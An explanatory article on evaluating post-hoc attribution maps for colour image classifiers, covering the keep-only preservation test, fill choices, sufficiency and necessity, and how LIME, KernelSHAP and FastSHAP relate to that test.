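# Do post-hoc explanations preserve an image classifier's prediction on colour images?

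## Colour images, classifiers and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and reading those numbers does not show why a picture received its label. Researchers have therefore developed methods that mark the parts of a picture responsible for the label. A simple way to check such a marking is to cover everything outside the marked parts and run the classifier again.

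In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) ran two explanation methods, FastSHAP and GradientSHAP, on one photograph that their classifier labels "English springer", a breed of spaniel. Each method produced a heat map, an overlay whose colours show how much each spot in the photograph counted towards the label. When they kept only the highest-scoring patches from each heat map and covered the rest, the classifier still returned "English springer" both times, though the FastSHAP patches took up less of the picture. The result depends largely on what the classifier takes as input and on what it means to cover part of a photograph.

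### The image as numbers

A digital colour image is an array of numbers whose three dimensions are height, width and colour channel. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which the channels are red, green and blue and each entry is a whole number from 0 to 255. A pixel is one position together with its three numbers. For example, a pixel with values (0, 0, 0) is black, (255, 255, 255) is white and (255, 255, 0) is yellow. Many classifiers take photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, so each input has 50,176 pixels and 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

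The network rarely receives these raw values. Engineers first normalise them, channel by channel:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the raw value, μ is the channel's average over the training images, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the average. If the red channel has an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, a raw value of 180 becomes 1, 120 becomes 0, and 0 becomes −2. The formula varies in practice. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019), a paper on attacks against classifiers, lists several for ImageNet photographs, including one that subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

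After this step, setting a pixel to zero in all three channels gives it the average colour of the whole dataset, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Black is now a clearly negative number. In the literature, "replacing pixels with zero" can therefore describe two quite different pictures. Alkhatib and Lowry normalise first and then cover with zeros, so the springer is surrounded by the average colour. Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, define covering as setting the red, green and blue values themselves to zero, which gives black.

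### From numbers to a label

The network turns its input into one number per class, the class score (also called a logit). A classifier with a thousand classes returns a thousand scores. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. For class c with score S_c,

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where the sum runs over all classes k. With three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities come out at about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. That class is the top predicted class, and it is the label the program returns.

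A class's probability depends on the scores of all classes. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated pictures typical of a class. A picture can reach a high probability for "goose" just by lowering the other classes' scores. The label also depends on all the scores, because it is the class with the highest one. If "English springer" scores 5 and "cocker spaniel" 3, and covering part of the photograph moves the scores to 4.9 and 5.1, the label changes even though the springer's score has hardly changed. Gevaert and colleagues built a measure around this case because measures that follow only the original class's score miss it.

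### Attribution maps and the three channels

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's prediction, produced after the prediction is made. For images, it is nearly always an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it mattered to the prediction. A heat map is an attribution map drawn in colours. Some methods, of which LIME is the best known, fit a simple stand-in model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. Others compute how sensitive the class score is to each input value, which gives a saliency map.

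Gevaert and colleagues define an attribution method as a function of a model, an image and a class. The same photograph therefore has different maps for "English springer" and "cocker spaniel", and a different network would change both. The map shows which parts of the image the network relies on. If a network has learned to recognise springers by the grass they stand on, a correct map highlights the grass, even if that looks odd to a person.

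In the formal definition, the function returns one score for each input number, or 150,528 scores for a photograph of the usual size. A heat map shows only 50,176, one per pixel, so the scores for the three colour channels have to be combined. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the three channels, while Gevaert and colleagues take the average in their own measurements. *There and Back Again* (2020), a study of saliency methods, treats this reduction as a separate building block and compares the sum, the largest absolute value and the norm (the length of the scores as a vector).

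The choice can change which pixels come out on top. Here are three invented pixels:

| Pixel | Red, green and blue scores | Average | Largest magnitude | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −3, 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.2 |
| B | +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |
| C | −3, 0, 0 | −1 | 3 | 3.0 |

Someone who keeps only the highest-scoring pixel will keep B if they use the average and A if they use the norm. With the largest magnitude, A and C tie, even though every non-zero score of C counts against the class. So two people can run the same method on the same prediction, keep different parts of the photograph, and get different results when they rerun the classifier. Methods that cover whole pixels or patches avoid this problem because they only measure the three channels together.

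However the single score is computed, it does not show which colour mattered where. Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, give the example of a painted bunting, a bird whose red belly, green back and blue head each correspond to a different channel. One heat map cannot show this. Adding a single ranking of the channels for the whole picture does not solve the problem, because the ranking would be the same for the belly as for the head. They instead score every combination of position and channel. In their tests, this identified the evidence for a class better than methods without this structure, but the gain was smaller on three-channel bird photographs than on satellite images with six or thirteen channels.

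How much the loss matters depends on the images. RISE scores positions in an image by covering random parts of it. Hatakeyama and colleagues extended the method to cover those parts in red, green, blue, white or black and produce one map per colour. For a stop sign, the maps showed that the red near the rim contributed strongly to the label. In another case, a classifier mistook a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles". The colour maps suggested that red at the centre of the sign would have raised the correct class's score, and the researchers suspected that overexposure had washed the colour out. An ordinary heat map could have highlighted the centre without indicating which colour mattered there.

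They also painted over pixels in order of importance, using the most damaging colour for each, and recorded how quickly the classifier's confidence fell (lower scores are better). On traffic signs, with the same type of network, plain RISE scored 0.063 and the colour version 0.020. On ImageNet photographs, the scores were 0.105 and 0.098. The measure favours the colour version by design, so its better scores are not very informative. The difference between the datasets is more informative. The colour version's advantage was much smaller on photographs, where many of the colour maps looked alike and texture seemed to matter more.

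One score per pixel is enough for the test with the springer, since the test either shows a pixel with all three of its numbers or covers it. But a region may pass because of its colour, its texture or its outline, and the map does not show which.

### The datasets and models that recur

This literature often uses four datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 pixels and one channel, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs used in a long-running recognition contest; the version Simonyan and colleagues used has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet; the version Alkhatib and Lowry used has 13,394 images.

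An ImageNet photograph at the usual size contains 192 times as many numbers as an MNIST digit, which is one reason a method that works on digits may work less well on photographs. The list of classes also matters. In Imagenette, the English springer is the only dog, and the other classes include a fish, a church and a parachute, so almost any visible part of the dog might be enough to keep the label. In the full ImageNet, the same part would have to be enough to distinguish a springer from over a hundred other breeds. A result from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how large a region the other would require.

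Much of the evidence on photographs comes from two types of network. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers. It slides small filters across the picture and has shortcuts that carry information past groups of layers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and passes information between all the patches. With a common patch size of 16 by 16 pixels, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches.

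### Why a photograph has no blank

Covering pixels affects digits and photographs differently. In MNIST, a raw pixel value of zero is the background, so *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, compares digits against an image of all zeros. Covering part of a digit with zeros removes a stroke and leaves the background unchanged.

Even in digit images, blank pixels can carry information. Erasing the left-hand curves of an 8 leaves a 3, so the absence of ink is itself evidence about the digit. Zero also represents the background only in raw pixel values. Once the data are normalised, zero represents the average pixel, a faint grey, and the background has a negative value.

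No colour in a photograph always means "missing". English springers, for example, often have black patches in their coats, so a black pixel can be part of the dog. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) observes that any value used for "missing" must come from the range of values an input can take, so a missing pixel looks the same as a real pixel of that colour. This ambiguity can also affect attribution maps. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates on ImageNet photographs that integrated gradients, a method that compares the photograph with a reference image, can never mark a purely black pixel as important if the reference is black.

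The average colour has a similar weakness. Gevaert and colleagues note that a pixel already close to the average hardly changes when the average replaces it, so covering the pixel may not remove its information. Researchers also use blurring and random noise, but *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that no replacement value can be justified theoretically as truly uninformative.

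People tend to read a black or grey patch as hiding something, but a network does not treat it that way unless trained to. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Back to the Baseline* by giving a classifier images made entirely of the replacement values. An uninformative image should produce nearly equal scores for all classes, but for most of the replacements they tried, the classifier confidently predicted particular classes. In the springer example, the flat, average-colour background around the pieces of dog may therefore also have contributed to the label.

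## What it means to preserve a prediction

If a classifier still returns "English springer" when only a few patches of a photograph are visible, it has preserved its prediction. The result's value as evidence about a heat map depends on how many patches remain, what replaces the others, and what the map was meant to show.

### The keep-only test

The test needs an image x, a classifier f and an attribution map for the class that f predicts. It has five steps:

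1. Rank the pixels, or the patches if the method scores patches, from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Cut the ranking at a threshold. The result is a mask m, with a 1 for every pixel above the cut and a 0 for every pixel below it. The pixels with a 1 form the kept region.
3. Choose a fill b, an image of the same size that supplies values for the removed pixels.
4. Build the altered image x_m = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b, where ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry.
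5. Run f on x_m and compare its top class with the top class for x.

The formula returns the original pixel where m is 1 and the fill where m is 0. With a black fill, a red value of 180 stays 180 inside the kept region and becomes 0 outside it. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) build their test images this way in *Learn to Rank* and average their results over three fills: black, the average colour and a blurred copy of the photograph.

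The threshold can be set to keep a fixed number of patches, a fixed share of the area, or enough pixels to account for a fixed share of the total score. The choice affects how much of the image is kept. If nearly all of a map's score falls on one ear, a cut at 90% of the total score keeps little more than the ear, while a cut at 30% of the area also keeps a good deal of fur and grass. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) instead adds up the pixel scores within each part of an object and removes whole parts, starting with the least important.

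### The preservation rate

One image gives a yes or a no. Over n images, the share of yeses is the preservation rate:

preservation rate = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ argmax f(m_i ⊙ x_i + (1 − m_i) ⊙ b) = argmax f(x_i) ]

Here argmax picks the class with the highest score, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the predicted label stays the same for 870 of 1,000 images, the rate is 0.87.

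The measure comes from *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), which called it post-hoc accuracy. L2X, the paper's method for instance-wise feature selection, trains a neural network to choose, for each input, exactly k features that are together as informative as possible about the model's output. On film reviews, the model gave its original label over 90% of the time when all but the ten selected words were replaced with zeros. The image test used handwritten 3s and 8s, cut into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. With four patches visible, the classifier gave its original label 95.8% of the time. This was an easy setting because the zero fill blends into the digits' background. *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* (Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian, 2021) applied the measure to small colour photographs and wrote it in the argmax form above.

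"Accuracy" is a slightly misleading name, because the comparison is with the model's own label for the full image, not the true label. L2X also has a weakness, since the choice of patches can itself give away the answer, as Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

A region that passes the keep-only test is sufficient for the prediction, given the fill. Necessity is a different property. A region is necessary if covering it, and leaving everything else visible, changes the label:

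argmax f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ b) ≠ argmax f(x)

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls the two procedures the Preservation Check and the Deletion Check. They can disagree completely, and a toy classifier shows how. Suppose a picture has four parts: two ears, a collar and a background. Each part counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is covered. The classifier computes

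dog score = 0.2 + 0.6 · max(ear1, ear2) + 0.1 · collar

and returns "dog" if the score is at least 0.5. The background has no effect. A second version of the classifier replaces max with min, so it needs to see both ears.

| Visible parts | Score with max | Score with min |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.9, dog | 0.9, dog |
| One ear only | 0.8, dog | 0.2, not dog |
| Both ears only | 0.8, dog | 0.8, dog |
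| Everything except one ear | 0.9, dog | 0.3, not dog |
| Everything except both ears | 0.3, not dog | 0.3, not dog |

With max, one ear is sufficient but not necessary, because the other ear is also sufficient. With min, both ears are necessary, and neither is sufficient alone. The pair is sufficient and necessary in both versions, and Kelly and Chockler (2025) call such a set complete in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They also require a sufficient explanation to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it is sufficient. With max, the pair passes the keep-only test but is not minimal, because one ear is enough.

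Some methods search for such regions. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) describes a "preservation game", which searches for the smallest region that keeps the class score high, and a "deletion game", which searches for the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop sharply. On the max classifier, the preservation game selects one ear and the deletion game selects two. On the min classifier, the results are reversed. Both answers are correct, so it makes little sense to ask which map is right without saying what it is for.

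Removing parts one at a time can also mislead when parts are redundant. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) weights each visual concept by the share of the class probability that is lost when its region is set to zero. If we treat the toy scores as probabilities, covering a single ear under max leaves the score unchanged, while covering the collar lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8, or by 11%. A map made from single-part removals would therefore rank the collar above both ears, even though the collar alone scores only 0.3. Treating the ears as one concept fixes this, because covering both lowers the score by 67%. Removing whole concepts, as *ConEx* does, helps with this kind of redundancy as long as the redundant parts belong to the same concept.

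Sufficiency also has a stricter meaning in logic, where a set of features explains a label only if it guarantees that label whatever values the other features take. One ear meets this standard under max. Nobody can try every possible content for the remaining pixels of a photograph, and the keep-only test tries just one, so a set of pixels can pass the test without guaranteeing the label. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for a ResNet-50 to return "ladybug". When they restored at most 20 more pixels from the photograph, the label changed to "eft", a young newt, although the model labelled the whole photograph "ladybug".

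### Insertion and deletion curves

The keep-only test depends on one threshold. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid choosing one by following the class probability over the whole ranking. For the deletion curve, they set pixels to zero in order of importance, a few at a time, and record the probability after each step. For the insertion curve, they start from a blurred copy of the image and put the original pixels back in the same order. The score is the area under each curve. In the notation of Schinagl and colleagues, with N pixels, target class t and M_k the mask that selects the top k pixels,

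deletion = (1/N) Σ_k f((1 − M_k) ⊙ x + M_k ⊙ b)_t

insertion = (1/N) Σ_k f(M_k ⊙ x + (1 − M_k) ⊙ b)_t

A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Every image along the insertion curve is a keep-only image at some threshold, so the keep-only test is one point on that curve, scored by the label instead of the probability.

A drawback of averaging over thresholds is that the scores depend on the classifier as well as on the map. The ranking ear, ear, collar, background is sensible for both toy classifiers. With max, its insertion scores after each step are 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.85; with min, the average is 0.70. Deletion averages 0.40 with max and 0.25 with min. The same ranking therefore looks better on the max classifier by insertion but better on the min classifier by deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues' results show a similar crossover. On ImageNet,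 their method scored 0.727 for insertion and 0.108 for deletion with ResNet-50, against 0.666 and 0.098 with VGG16, an older convolutional network. These scores can rank maps for one network, but they are a poor way to compare maps across networks.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that the deletion curve favours sharply focused maps and the insertion curve favours spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because the early steps stay close to a real photograph, whereas insertion, in that study, starts from a completely black image. The keep-only test is more like insertion in this respect, because if it keeps 10% of a photograph, the other 90% is fill.

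The choice of fill can change which explanation scores best. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that on handwritten digits, explanations tended to score better on both curves when they had removed pixels in the same way as the evaluation did.

### Surrogate fit, infidelity and human agreement

"Fidelity" is the most confusing word in this literature. It sometimes means the preservation rate, and sometimes surrogate fit, which is how closely a local surrogate g reproduces the classifier's outputs on altered copies z_j of one image. Researchers usually report it as

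R² = 1 − Σ_j w_j (f(z_j) − g(z_j))² / Σ_j w_j (f(z_j) − f̄)²

where the weights w_j favour copies that resemble the original and f̄ is the weighted average output. A value of 1 means a perfect copy. But R² summarises many altered images, and the keep-only test uses one. A surrogate can fit well on average and still be wrong about the one image that contains only its top-ranked patches. The reverse is possible too: a linear surrogate cannot reproduce the max classifier exactly, yet its top-ranked ear passes the test. The 2022 review warns that fidelity in this sense does not evaluate correctness, although papers sometimes present it that way.

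Infidelity, introduced by Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, checks the sizes of the scores as well as their order:

infidelity = E_I [ (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here, I is a random change to the image, φ is the attribution map, and E_I is the average over changes. The product I · φ is the drop in output that the map predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. A perfect map has an infidelity of 0.

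The max classifier has no perfect map. Covering either ear alone changes nothing, so each ear should score 0. Covering both lowers the output by 0.6, so the two scores should add up to 0.6. No pair of scores meets both conditions, but a map that ranks an ear first still passes the keep-only test.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested infidelity and three related measures on decision trees, whose workings they could read. They trained the trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. They took the explanation of each prediction from the tree itself and regarded it as perfect, but none of the four measures gave these explanations a perfect average score. Infidelity averaged about 6 on images with a black background and ranged from 0 to 481.

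The reference explanations are open to question, however. The researchers weighted each pixel on a tree's decision path by an impurity criterion, which reflects how well the pixel splits the training data. These weights need not match the drop in a single prediction, and infidelity penalises any mismatch in scale. The comparison between backgrounds is stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced the black backgrounds with textures, a correlation-based measure, which ignores scale, fell from 0.79 to 0.30. Covering part of a texture creates an image unlike anything in the training data, whereas covering part of a plain black image changes little besides the shapes.

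Other evaluations compare explanations with human judgement. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, and the overall score is hits / (hits + misses). Petsiuk and colleagues used it, but warned that it cannot establish what caused a prediction. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, for example, a correct map would count as a miss. Chen and colleagues showed people only the ten words selected from each film review and asked them to judge the sentiment. People agreed with the model on 84.4% of the reviews. This is good evidence that the words mean something to readers, whereas a kept region can preserve the label without meaning anything to people.

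### Hard cases

Keeping the entire image always passes. The altered image is then identical to the original, and a random ranking does as well as any other. A preservation rate therefore means little without the sparsity, the share of the image that the explanation keeps. Covert and colleagues set out three ways in which existing methods combine the two. With u(S) for the model's output when only the set S is visible, a method can

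- find the smallest S for which u(S) is at least some chosen value;
- find the S of a fixed size that makes u(S) as large as possible;
- maximise u(S) − λ|S|, where λ sets the price of each extra pixel.

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines an explanation by preservation as the smallest image region that must remain to preserve the model's output.

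An empty explanation can also preserve a prediction. If the classifier labels a plain grey image "truck", every truck photograph keeps its label with no pixels visible. This alone gives a preservation rate of 50% with two equally common classes and 0.1% with a thousand. Panda and colleagues' colour photographs contained only birds and trucks, so L2X's score of 0.51 with 20% of the pixels visible is close to worthless, though the same score on the full ImageNet would be remarkable.

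A better baseline is a random region of the same size. The 2022 review recommends this comparison, and Panda and colleagues based a second measure on it, which takes the probability of the class with the selected patches visible and subtracts its probability with the same number of random patches visible. On pictures of T-shirts and shoes, the gradient-based method Grad-CAM preserved 59% of labels with four patches, which looks slightly better than chance. But it scored −0.11 on the second measure, so the class was more probable with random patches visible than with the selected ones.

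A classifier can also keep the same label while its confidence drops sharply. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a washbasin that ResNet-50 recognises with a confidence of 0.6. A very small region of the image is sufficient for the same label, but the confidence falls to 0.04. With a thousand classes, 0.04 can still be the highest value. The region fully passes the test, even though 93% of the confidence is lost. The researchers needed 82% of the image to recover the original 0.6 exactly.

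Confidence can also rise when only part of an image is kept. In one example from *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole. Schinagl and colleagues use the map to mask the background, then report the average drop in confidence and how often confidence increases. On their main vision transformer, the method with the most increases raised confidence in the predicted class for 46% of images. Matching the original confidence is a much stricter requirement than keeping the label, and meeting the usual threshold for one does not guarantee meeting the other's.

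Finally, the original prediction may be wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of sheep in which ResNet-50 detects a cow, and their map traces the "cow" to a black sheep. If only the black sheep is left visible, the prediction is preserved when the model still outputs "cow". This is the right criterion because the explanation is of the model's mistake, but it means that a high preservation rate is no evidence of a good classifier. Schinagl and colleagues keep preservation and classifier quality apart by scoring maps for the predicted class and the true class separately.

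### From a changed label to an unfaithful map

When the label changes, it is tempting to conclude that the explanation is unfaithful. Written out, the argument is:

1. The map amounts to a claim that its highest-scoring region is enough for the prediction.
2. The threshold keeps all of that region.
3. The fill takes away what the covered pixels contributed and adds nothing of its own.
4. With only the kept region visible, the classifier returns a different label.
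5. Therefore the region is not enough, and the map is unfaithful.

The experiment establishes only the changed label. The other premises are assumptions, and each can fail while the map is perfectly good.

A correct map may fail the test because of where the threshold is set. For the min classifier, a correct map gives the two ears equal scores. If the test keeps only one part, it has to break the tie, the remaining ear scores 0.2 and the label changes. Keeping the same number of patches for every image can cause this problem, because some images need more evidence than others. A larger threshold is not always safer. In the ladybug example, a slightly larger region lost a label that the smaller one had kept. Testing several thresholds is therefore a sensible precaution, and failure at every tested threshold short of the full image is much stronger evidence against a map than failure at 10%.

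The fill may itself affect the prediction. Suppose the max classifier also subtracts 0.4 whenever it detects a large flat grey area. The original picture has none, so its score is still 0.9. Covering everything but one ear with grey gives a score of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The label changes, although the ear would be sufficient without the penalty for grey. The outline of the kept region can also affect the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may be classified as "balloon".

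The remaining assumption, that the map is meant to mark a region sufficient for the prediction, gets the least attention. A map from the deletion game marks a region whose removal destroys the prediction. For the min classifier that region is a single ear, so a map marking one ear is correct for the deletion game but fails the keep-only test.

Gradients are a more common example. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient minimises infidelity in the limit of tiny changes to one input value at a time, but covering most of a photograph is a large change to many values. Suppose the min classifier receives one ear at full strength, 1, and the other slightly faded, at 0.95. Of the two ears, only the faded one limits the score, so the gradient is 0.6 for the faded ear, 0.1 for the collar and 0 for the strong ear. These values correctly describe the effect of small changes. But if the test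 keeps only the top two parts, the faded ear and the collar, the score drops from 0.87 to 0.3 and the classifier no longer predicts "dog". Such a failure is a good reason not to present the gradient map as the evidence that was enough for the label, but it doesn't show that the gradient was computed incorrectly or that it misdescribes how the network responds to small changes.

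## Local surrogates: LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP seem better suited to the keep-only test than gradients because, like the test, they cover whole patches of the image and record the classifier's outputs. Each then fits a local surrogate to these outputs and uses it to estimate the importance of every patch. Many errors can arise between recording the outputs and producing the final map.

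### LIME on one photograph

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the image version does with its default settings:

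1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, and groups points that cluster together. A typical result is about 100 superpixels.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, every superpixel has an even chance of being switched off, which means that its own average colour replaces it.
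3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class to be explained.
4. Give each copy a weight that is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the list of visible superpixels.
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually the top five.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the aim as a single objective:

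ξ(x) = argmin_g [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

f is the classifier's probability for the class, z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which superpixels are visible in it, and π_x(z) is the copy's weight. L is therefore the surrogate's squared error near the original image. Ω penalises complexity. In the 2016 paper it is infinite for any model with more than K non-zero coefficients, so the explanation can use at most K superpixels. This problem is too hard to solve directly, so the paper's algorithm first picks K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

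The default software instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients a little but keeps all of them, and it cuts the list only when it draws the picture. The fitted model may therefore use 100 superpixels while the user sees five, and its R² is little indication of how well those five alone approximate the classifier.

The weights deserve a closer look, because they decide what "local" means. By default, a copy with a share v of its superpixels visible gets the weight exp(−(1 − √v)² / 0.125). That is 0.67 for a copy with 60% visible, 0.50 for half and 0.34 for 40%. A copy with only five of 100 superpixels visible would get 0.008, but such copies practically never occur. If a coin toss decides each of 100 superpixels, nearly every copy has between 35 and 65 of them visible. So the surrogate is fitted to half-covered photographs, and the keep-only test then uses one that is almost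 entirely covered. (The sampling in the 2016 paper was different: it also drew the number of visible superpixels at random, so sparse copies did turn up.)

LIME can still find the features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained text classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME recovered over 90% of those words. They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 participants named snow as something the classifier might be using, and 25 did afterwards. An advantage of both tests is that the researchers knew the right answer, but models that rely on ten words or a snowy background are about the easiest cases for LIME.

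### KernelSHAP and FastSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's linear surrogate and objected to its weights, which they regarded as heuristic. They wanted the scores to be Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose someone uncovers the superpixels of a photograph one at a time, in random order, and credits each with the change in the classifier's output at the moment it appears. A superpixel's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With M superpixels and f(S) for the output when only the set S is visible,

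φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain superpixel i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among linear surrogates of this kind, only the one built from Shapley values has three properties together. The scores and the output for the fully covered image add up to the output for the original image. A feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero. And if the classifier changes so that a superpixel contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall.

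The formula needs the output for every possible set, which is out of the question for 100 superpixels. KernelSHAP gets round this with a second theorem: a weighted linear regression gives exactly the Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and each copy z′ has the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of visible superpixels and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many. The regression can then work from a sample of copies. For the fully visible and fully covered images the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the classifier on both.

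These weights favour copies that are almost empty or almost complete. With 100 superpixels, about 29% of the remaining weight falls on copies with ten or fewer visible, so KernelSHAP uses some images somewhat like those in the keep-only test, but with randomly chosen visible patches. Dropping the penalty also means that every superpixel gets a score, so the user has to choose a cutoff.

KernelSHAP solves a new regression for each image, which is slow. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a neural network to output the scores directly. They did not need to know any true Shapley values to train it, because the network minimises the same squared error as the regression, averaged over many images:

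loss = E [ ( v(s) − v(0) − s · φ_net(x, y) )² ]

The average is over training images x, classes y and sets of visible patches s, drawn in proportion to the Shapley weights. v(s) is the output with only s visible, v(0) is the output with everything covered, and φ_net denotes the network's scores. On Imagenette, KernelSHAP took about 1,090 minutes to explain 1,000 photographs, or 65 seconds each. FastSHAP explained all 1,000 in about 2.5 seconds, after 146 minutes of training, so it saves time for more than about 135 explanations. On CIFAR-10, where training took longer, the break-even point is about 1,500 explanations.

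FastSHAP also changes what the scores describe, because by default v is the output of a second network trained to imitate the classifier's predictions when patches are missing. The map then shows what can be inferred about the original label from the visible patches, which may differ from how the original classifier responds when missing patches are set to zero. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with zeros and with the second network, and measured how often the label stayed the same, averaged over shares of the image from 0% to 100%. On Imagenette, KernelSHAP scored 0.77 with zeros and 0.82 with the second network, and FastSHAP scored 0.79. A third network, also trained on partly covered images, predicted the labels for this test, so these numbers are not preservation rates for the original classifier.

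Nobody can compute true Shapley values for a photograph, so it is unknown how close FastSHAP's image scores come to them. The estimates were accurate on tabular data, where the researchers could compare them with the true values. For images, the researchers also dropped the requirement that the scores add up to the classifier's output.

### Two classifiers with the same scores

The toy dog classifier, which looks for two ears and a collar, shows why a surrogate can fit equally well whether or not the test is passed. It has four parts, so there are only 16 altered copies, and we can fit a linear model to all of them with equal weights. Covert and colleagues showed that such a fit scores each part by the average output with the part visible minus the average output with it covered, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value.

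In the max version, where one ear is enough, uncovering an ear adds 0.6 if the other ear is covered and nothing otherwise. The other ear is covered in half the copies, so the coefficient is 0.3. In the min version, where both ears are needed, uncovering an ear adds 0.6 only if the other is visible, which is also the case in half the copies, so the coefficient is again 0.3.

| | Max version | Min version |
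|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of each ear | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coefficient of the collar | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coefficient of the background | 0 | 0 |
| Constant term | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| R² | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Surrogate's score for one ear alone | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Classifier's score for one ear alone | 0.8, dog | 0.2, not dog |

The two versions have identical heat maps and the same surrogate fit, but keeping one ear preserves the prediction only in the max version. A good surrogate fit therefore doesn't show that an explanation preserves the prediction, which has to be tested directly.

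The constant term differs between the two versions, and with it each surrogate's score for one ear alone falls on the correct side of the 0.5 threshold. But a heat map doesn't show the constant, so the user never sees it. Shapley weights remove even this difference. They also give each ear 0.3, because each ear comes first in half of all orders, and they fix the constant at 0.2, the score of the fully covered picture. The KernelSHAP surrogates of the two classifiers are therefore identical, and both return exactly 0.5 for one ear alone.

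### Interactions that a linear model cannot express

The ears are an example of an interaction, in which the effect of one part depends on another. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out a more general case, using a shape detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, each gets a LIME coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), which their runs on a handwritten digit confirmed. The coefficient is about 0.5 for two superpixels and 0.06 for five, although each superpixel is just as necessary for the detector to return 1.

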